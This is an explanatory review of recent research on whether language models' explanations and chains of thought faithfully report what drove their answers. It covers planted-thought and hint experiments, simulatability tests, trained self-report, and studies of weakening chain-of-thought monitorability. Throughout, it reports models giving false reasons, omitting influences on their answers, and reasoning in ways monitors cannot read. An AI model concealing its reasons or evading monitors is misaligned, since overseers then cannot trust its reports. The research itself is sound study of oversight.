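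Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how models explain their answers when asked afterwards. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out. Some of these thoughts gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and others gave a hateful one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The model continued from the inserted thought, and the researchers then asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

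| Model | Planted reason | Still listed the expected item (%) | Admitted the planted reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | hateful | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mild | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | hateful | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | mild | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | hateful | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | mild | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The planted thoughts clearly changed the lists. When asked why, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. The 30,000 follow-up questions seem to include cases where the model had kept the item in its list, so the real rate at which models admitted the planted thoughts' influence may be somewhat higher, particularly for DeepSeek-R1. Such cases could not explain the results for the Qwen models, which nearly always dropped the item.

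Some replies described the planted thought, so the models apparently still had access to their earlier reasoning. If so, this isn't confabulation like Anna's explanation of her soup, because she didn't know why she had chosen it. Qwen3-235B reported the mild reason four times as often as the hateful one, although it had the same access to both. Post-training probably made it less likely to repeat the hateful one.

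Hao and colleagues go further and suggest that the models conceal the reason systematically, but their evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone is weak. They found that activations in Qwen3-8B during the invented explanations aligned with directions for sycophancy and dishonesty. The correlations reached 0.56 and 0.41, but these are the highest values across 50 questions, and the correlation with a direction for "evil" reached 0.44.

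Models respond very differently when asked directly about the hints. After each answer, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In the ordinary condition, 99.4% of replies confirmed noticing the hint. He concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them.

However, the models could reread the hint before replying, as the PocketOS agent could reread its rules. The question also suggested that there was a hint, and Mehta's other results indicate that such prompting affects what models report. When he told models in advance to report any hints, they always did so in the main experiment, but in a control test they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. Their accuracy also fell by 15.9 percentage points.

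### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model doesn't need to write out any steps to choose D because a professor recommends it, so the hint can change the answer without appearing in the text. Harder tasks may require written steps, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A model that needs more steps than these layers allow has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too.

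*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes another study in which written steps influenced the answer more when problems required more computation and when models were trained specifically to reason.

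Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that even the hint experiments exaggerate the problem, because an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the usual method classed at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also found that reasoning could carry part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Haiku's 0.8 did the same, so this finding doesn't show that such reasoning is a good explanation.

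Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. Given a professor's hint, Google's Gemma-3-4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete, since more attempts should not help if the model never discloses the hint. But if each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user who reads a single explanation would usually see no mention of it. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks.

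The argument from difficulty also applies more to the steps than to the reasons behind them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes finding out which steps a model took from finding out why it gave an answer. An agent writing a long plan may have to write down its calculations, but it may not have to mention that an email from its user made it prefer one plan.

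Models can also do more and more without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including ones that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

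Part of the cause seems to be pretraining. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A network that predicts text better has evidently learned to do more in each forward pass. If so, developers can't keep reasoning visible just by avoiding training that punishes honest reasoning, because ordinary improvements in pretraining also make written reasoning less necessary.

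Architecture may matter too. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that OpenAI has changed its models so they can think for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

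None of this shows that the models are hiding anything on purpose. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so a company serving millions of requests would have to pay more to use it.

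## Whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do

Hint experiments check an explanation against one cause that researchers planted. Most of the explanations people ask for are of outputs where nobody planted a cause, such as a prediction that an employee will resign. Researchers can still test such an explanation, because it implies what the model will do in other cases. If the model predicts that she will resign because she is new, it should rate a similar employee who has been there for years as less likely to resign.

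### Guessing with and without the explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers. One model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers also ask it a slightly changed version of the question. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and the changed question, and guesses the new answer. It then guesses again after also seeing the explanation. If the explanation describes what the first model bases its answers on, the second guess should be right more often.

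In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation cited mainly her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay was low and her post junior for her age and education. The example was then changed to give her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation but wrongly from the other model's.

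The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), compares the predictors' accuracy A in the two conditions:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors guessed right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. Wrong guesses therefore fell from 27.5% to 17.95%, a reduction of 34.7%. This is a net figure because explanations can also turn right guesses into wrong ones. Zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative number would mean that they misled predictors.

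Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most pairs, both questions asked for a prediction about a patient, employee, bank customer or worker, and they differed in at most two details. The other pairs were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All five predictors wrong with explanation (%) |
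|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
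| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong guesses. The gain from explanations rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen family, but in the Gemma family nearly all the improvement came between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning effort made little difference. In Olmo 3, the only family whose training stages the researchers could compare, the gain rose during post-training.

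Part of the gain may arise simply because a paragraph of reasons makes an answer look firm. Without explanations, the predictors expected the first model to change its answer too often. When it had kept its answer, they wrongly guessed that it had switched in 17–39% of cases, depending on the predictor, and explanations cut this to 12–20%. The stronger predictors made this mistake less often and also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, which cut its errors by about 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B.

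Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to explain odd behaviour from real conversations. They too found that an explanation's effect depends on the predictor. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than other sensible explanations do. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, with advantages ranging from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

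A model's own explanations consistently help predictors more than borrowed ones do, but the difference is small. GPT-5's own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for borrowed ones. In every model family, borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

The other model was also explaining its own answer rather than the first model's, whereas Anna's friend was trying to work out Anna's reasons. The friend might have done better than a stranger explaining why she had ordered soup herself.

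Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. A model answered a question about a passage, and a predictor guessed its answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct guesses by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. But Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor was guessing Llama's own answers and still added 18.2 on average when it was guessing other models' answers. In one case the reasoning helped because it included the fact that the passage never mentioned the office the question was about, which is information about the passage rather than the model.

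Among the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the short explanations written for users helped predictors more than the full chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The tasks probably account for the difference. Extra detail about a passage helps with a new question about it, but when only a patient's age has changed, the predictor mainly needs to know how much age affects the model's answer.

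Both studies used language models as predictors. An earlier paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), used people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Four men and four women

The gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning predictors did worse with the model's explanations than they would have without them.

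In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. It could go straight into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people outside the car.

The researchers then swapped the men and the women, so that going straight would kill four women, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A predictor that relied on the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of not taking active measures to harm people, and it too changed its choice after the swap.

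The swap changed nothing the principle refers to, so the principle can't have determined both answers. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so a model that was about equally likely to give either answer could have switched by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models switch in the same direction.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6–15% of cases. The figure doesn't exclude cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so it probably overstates the harm that the explanations did.

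A model's explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned over $50,000 in 1994, and its explanation discussed her job, education and the pay gap between men and women. It did not mention race or marital status, yet when the woman was Black and divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. Because both details changed at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Across the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This pattern seems to reflect the models' difficulty describing how they used complicated information more than a habit of hiding prejudice.

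### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also predict its own behavior by proposing an edit to the question that would reverse its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In their example, a model labels the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. When asked for a minimal edit that would make the review positive, it writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The same model then labels the new review in a fresh conversation, and the explanation counts as faithful if the label flips.

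Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model flipped its own label 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time. Across all the settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

But a model can pass this test without knowing anything about itself. Anyone who can write a favourable review can change the label, and larger models write better. The standard prompt didn't tell the model that it was the classifier.

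The test is harder if the edit must also be as small as possible. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used questions with so few possible inputs that they could ask a model about every one and find exactly where its answer changed. In one example, the model said whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million for all 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

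When asked for any edit that would flip the answer, models nearly always succeeded, but often by changing far more than necessary. To raise a house's value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest sufficient edit, models usually changed too little to flip the answer. On questions about income, the success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any of the three topics.

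In 30 samples of one DeepSeek model's reasoning, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. The model often referred to the boundary as if it were another model's. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

More capable models did no better on this test, which seems to conflict with the strong effect of size that Kalyvas and colleagues report. But the smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the newer study came below that size.

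Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to list the words responsible for its label and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. For Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits on marked words rose from 42.5% to 60.2%. But its label flipped less often, 82.4% of the time instead of 92.0%, so the explanations became a worse guide to what the model would do.

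The paper concludes that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but its results are mixed. Compared with the standard prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in all six settings with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more. Nobody rated how convincing the edits were, so "more convincing" here means closer to what the annotators had marked.

### Right prediction, unknown cause

Even Anna's stock answer about soup in January would help her friend predict what she will order in July. Similarly, a model may state a sensible medical rule because its training text is full of such rules, and usually follow the rule for the same reason. Its explanation would then help a predictor even though it didn't draw on whatever produced this particular answer. A high gain is therefore evidence that an explanation names factors that affect the model's answers, but not that the explanation is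 a grounded report.

The result also depends on which changed questions the researchers choose. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 95 to 36 + 59, and would correctly predict its answer to any other sum it gets right. To expose the false explanation, the researchers would need sums on which carrying and Haiku's real method give different answers. The pedestrian example worked because the swap changed gender without affecting how the stated principle applied.

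A claim about a model's behaviour can be correct and still leave the mechanism unknown. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2–9 instead of 2–11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the line's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The names clearly caused the error, but the experiment doesn't show how the network went from the names to the wrong range. For this reason, the paper uses "explanation" only for claims about behaviour.

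A low gain also doesn't prove that explanations are unfaithful, because a model that answers partly at random can't be fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score only 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores for both models were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

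### A dispute about the measures

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a position paper that existing measures of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Many of these measures change the input, often by deleting the words that an explanation cites, and check whether the answer changes. They object that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also rely on its training instead of the input, so that it still labels a review as positive after every favourable word has been deleted. Unnatural text can also cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal.

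These are good reasons to distrust a single changed answer, including GPT-5.2's switch in the pedestrian example. But researchers can deal with much of the problem with better tests. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each version of a prompt. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from existing datasets instead of deleting words, and allowed two details to change together. They also tried three wordings of the prompt on Qwen 3 32B, and the gain stayed between 26% and 30%. That check covered only one model and three of the seven topics. A stronger check would also include edits that don't alter the meaning, such as removing a comma, and count how many answers change.

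The objection about ignored input is weaker. If a model says it relied on certain words but gives the same answer without them, its explanation may well be wrong, and the test is meant to detect such errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave prediction tests out of their discussion because they consider such tests rooted in the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility, so their argument applies less directly to the gain measure than to deleting words.

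They would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so this standard still requires measuring faithfulness. A hospital that wanted to rely on a model's stated reasons would have to test them, preferably on altered versions of the kinds of cases it treats, with several runs of each.

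## Whether accurate self-description can be learned

Ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanations against its behaviour. To test whether a model can learn to describe itself accurately, researchers fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) to behave in a new way, then ask it about that behaviour. Because they chose the behaviour, they can tell whether the description is right.

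### From risky choices to "risk-seeking"

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples showed only which option to choose and never labelled either one as risky (Wang, Engels and colleagues, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). Yet when asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, a fine-tuned model answered "Risk-seeking" (quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

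Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the test with this behaviour and two others from the original study: writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without saying it first. The fine-tuned models described their new behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about code, and 68–72% about the game.

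A much smaller change worked nearly as well. Bozoukov and colleagues altered a single layer so that it could add only one direction, in varying amounts, to its output. With this change, the rates were 100% for risk, 85% for code and 56–66% for the game.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a change like this even when it isn't restricted to one direction. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the vectors that fine-tuning added at one layer lay almost along a single line, even when the model was reading unrelated text about the battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be cautious, this direction most strongly promoted tokens that included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Adding a single trained vector to the otherwise unchanged model produced both the choices and the matching self-descriptions.

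This suggests that the model already had a concept of risk. Strengthening that concept made the choices in the training examples more probable and also changed how the model described itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the result as a sign that such self-descriptions depend partly on introspection. But a stronger concept of risk might make a model more likely to mention risk in any answer. If the model also described a stranger as risk-seeking, its description of itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

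Fine-tuning also doesn't seem to activate a general ability for self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated. Adding the direction for one behaviour produced the matching self-description for the other in only 10–22% of answers.

### Five random weights

A model asked whether it prefers risk or safety has an even chance of guessing correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences much harder to guess. They fine-tuned the models on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between flats, and Jason Bourne chose between central vacuum systems.

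For each character, a program drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

The table is a worked example using one pair of vacuum systems from the study. The weights and ranges are invented. Each difference is a share of the attribute's full range, so watts and gallons are comparable.

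| Attribute | System A | System B | Difference (A − B) | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | −40 | +18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.15 | +70 | +10.5 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | +25 | +10.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.35 | −90 | −31.5 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | +10 | +2.0 |

The contributions add up to 9.8, so Bourne chooses A, even though it is louder and has weaker suction. A model that relied on common sense would describe him as liking suction and disliking noise, and both descriptions would be wrong.

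In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models new pairs of options and asked only for the five weights, so the models had no earlier choices to look back at. To find the weights the models actually used, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and calculated which weights best predicted those choices. The table gives the correlations between the reported and calculated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

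| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Before fine-tuning, the models' answers hardly matched the weights, so general knowledge can't explain their success afterwards. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, which raised that share to about 55%.

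Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the correlation of about 0.80 found in people choosing homes. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an average over individuals and nobody had trained those people on correct reports.

Training on correct reports also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But the models' preferences for the new characters came from their ordinary beliefs about what such characters would like, so they could have got many of the answers right by using common sense. The training may partly have taught the models to express common-sense judgements on a scale from −100 to 100.

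### Accurate choices before accurate reports

OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of GPT-4o, so outside researchers can't examine how it produces these reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the layers. The training examples again contained only choices.

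The researchers measured how well the weights a model used correlated with those assigned to the character (decision performance) and with those the model stated (faithfulness). They compared two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training.

| Measure | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

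At checkpoint 1000 the model already chose much as the characters would, but its reports of its preferences were poor. By checkpoint 3000 its choices had improved a little and its reports had improved a great deal, although it had not been trained to report. A model can therefore learn a preference well enough to act on it before it can report it accurately.

Smaller Qwen models also reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports did not become accurate. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, so their stated weights tended to run opposite to the real ones. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, only the one with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately. The delay did not appear in this family, where reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor.

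The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's early reports were much better when it could write out its reasoning before answering, though the researchers tested this on only one training run. The model might have been able to work out its preferences in writing before it could state them directly.

### Where the preferences are

To locate the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues used ablation, which means removing parts of a network to see what depends on them. They removed the adapters from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on through all 64 layers. At each step they measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the assigned weights. They also repeated the process starting from the last layer.

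The layer where the match has fallen halfway shows roughly where the preferences are located. That layer was five or six layers earlier at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000.

The layer at which a result forms could matter, because a late result leaves few layers to turn it into words. A preference that enters at layer 49 of 64 could still affect the choice between A and B but come too late for the model to state it. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences enter early enough to reach the layers that put such information into words.

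The shift could also have been a side effect of longer training. To test this, the researchers limited which layers of the 14-billion-parameter model could learn the preferences. The model has 40 layers and had failed to report accurately when all of them had adapters. This time the researchers trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers and froze the rest.

Reports were markedly more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and decision performance remained at least 0.75. Having fewer weights to train does not explain the improvement, since faithfulness was about zero or negative when they froze the early layers and trained only later ones. This is stronger evidence than the ablations because the researchers changed which layers they trained, and the accuracy of the reports changed as a result.

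### The same parts for choosing and reporting

An accurate report could still come from a separate store of information that happens to agree with the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the same parts of a model produced both the choices and the reports. They trained small adapters, each on a single new character, on top of either checkpoint 1000 or checkpoint 3000. This gave 32 pairs in which both models had seen the same examples and chose well, but only the one built on checkpoint 3000 reported accurately.

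For each model, the researchers gradually turned the new adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which produced two lists of scores. They calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

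The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and at layer 49 in the others.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that scored highest for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

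The similarity score can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Scores varied so much among the accurate reporters that many overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. Every accurate reporter was built on checkpoint 3000 and every inaccurate one on checkpoint 1000, so something else that changed between the checkpoints could have contributed to the difference in scores. Among the characters built on checkpoint 1000, those with higher similarity tended to give more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20.

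Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". Anna's January answer about soup was a correct confabulation.

### Training on explanations

In these experiments, accurate reports mostly appeared as a by-product of training on choices. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on explanations directly, using experiments on the models to find the right answers. They asked about three things:

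- **What a feature responds to.** The researchers inserted a vector from the model's activations into the prompt and asked what kind of text activates it. If the vector is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **What would happen if an activation changed.** A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". It then has to predict whether its answer would change if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of".
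- **Whether part of the input mattered.** The model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and has to predict what it would answer without the hint.

The table compares a model trained to explain itself, a different model trained to explain it, and the original model without this training. The first row gives a judge's ratings out of 100, and the other rows give the percentage of exactly correct answers.

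| Question (model explained) | Explaining itself | Another model explaining it | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Changed activations (Qwen3-8B) | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Hints (Qwen3-8B) | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions where this happened about half the time. Models' descriptions of their broader tendencies can be just as unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. The models gave very similar answers when asked again, so consistency wasn't a sign of accuracy.

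Models explaining themselves also needed fewer training examples than models explaining other models. With 0.8% of the features used for full training, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen, trained to explain Llama, reached 24–66%. This matters because a correct label for each feature is hard to obtain.

The advantage on features probably comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The slightly older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, because its vectors have a different length and it had to learn to translate Llama-3.1-8B's. Training this translation beforehand raised its score to 74.1.

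Translation can't explain the advantage on hints, because both models received the same text and no inserted vectors. But a copy of Qwen could answer the question again while ignoring the hint, then report the result. It would then predict Qwen well without any access to how the hint had affected the original answer.

Training can also improve explanations by teaching a model what usually matters in a task. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two older models to name the word that most affected their label for a text. They identified that word by blanking out each word in turn. On a sentiment test, blanking out the word named by the 13-billion-parameter model changed its label 25.5% of the time after training, up from 14.0%. This training also helped with rewriting a text to change the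 label. But a model could improve at both tasks by learning that words such as "hate" usually decide sentiment.

### Stored knowledge or a view of the decision

Anna may have learned from her family that she orders soup when she is cold. If she stopped, she might still say that she does. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the same problem in fine-tuned models. Training a model to take risks might also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking", which it could repeat even if it no longer took them. They call this causal bypassing, because the training causes the accurate report without going through the preference itself.

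Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the choices and the self-descriptions might be "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues likewise say that fine-tuning might have taught their models to state the right weights without looking inward. Singh and colleagues praise the study's controls against guessing from the prompt but raise the same objection.

Fine-tuning teaches models to state facts that no training example contains, even when the facts aren't about the model. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which a model trained on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities can then name the city. Similarly, a model might infer Bourne's taste in vacuum systems from his choices and store it as a fact about Bourne.

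*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives an even simpler example. After researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly assigned words, it could also answer "What will my first word likely be?" for those prompts. According to the paper, it could do this because it had linked each prompt to its words, and the link also worked for questions about the prompt.

The results from Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models that reported accurately did not rely on a record entirely separate from what produced their choices. If the same parts of the adapter produce both choices and reports, changing those parts should affect both. But a model could be using one stored set of preferences for both tasks, without observing its decisions as it makes them. Its reports would then be based on those preferences, but could miss anything unusual about a particular decision,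 such as a hint that overrode them.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to explain its behaviour still explains it accurately after the behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers, using explanations that were correct for the original model. The training also changed some of the model's answers, so some of the explanations no longer matched its behaviour. A model that had only memorised the explanations should have kept describing its old behaviour.

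Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judgements about personal disputes and 63% for refusals of requests. To get this result, the researchers also had to penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

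Guo and colleagues then swapped activations between questions and found that swaps which changed the answer usually changed the explanation in the same direction. Across layers and positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The explanations therefore depended on much of the same computation as the answers. When explaining itself, the model could still have been working out a new answer rather than observing how it had reached the first one.

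The most direct test of bypassing is to change an internal state and check whether the report changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using states they could set exactly, such as the activation of one neuron. They fine-tuned small models to read a text and then report the neuron's value at a particular word. With ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the neuron's values when no one had altered them.

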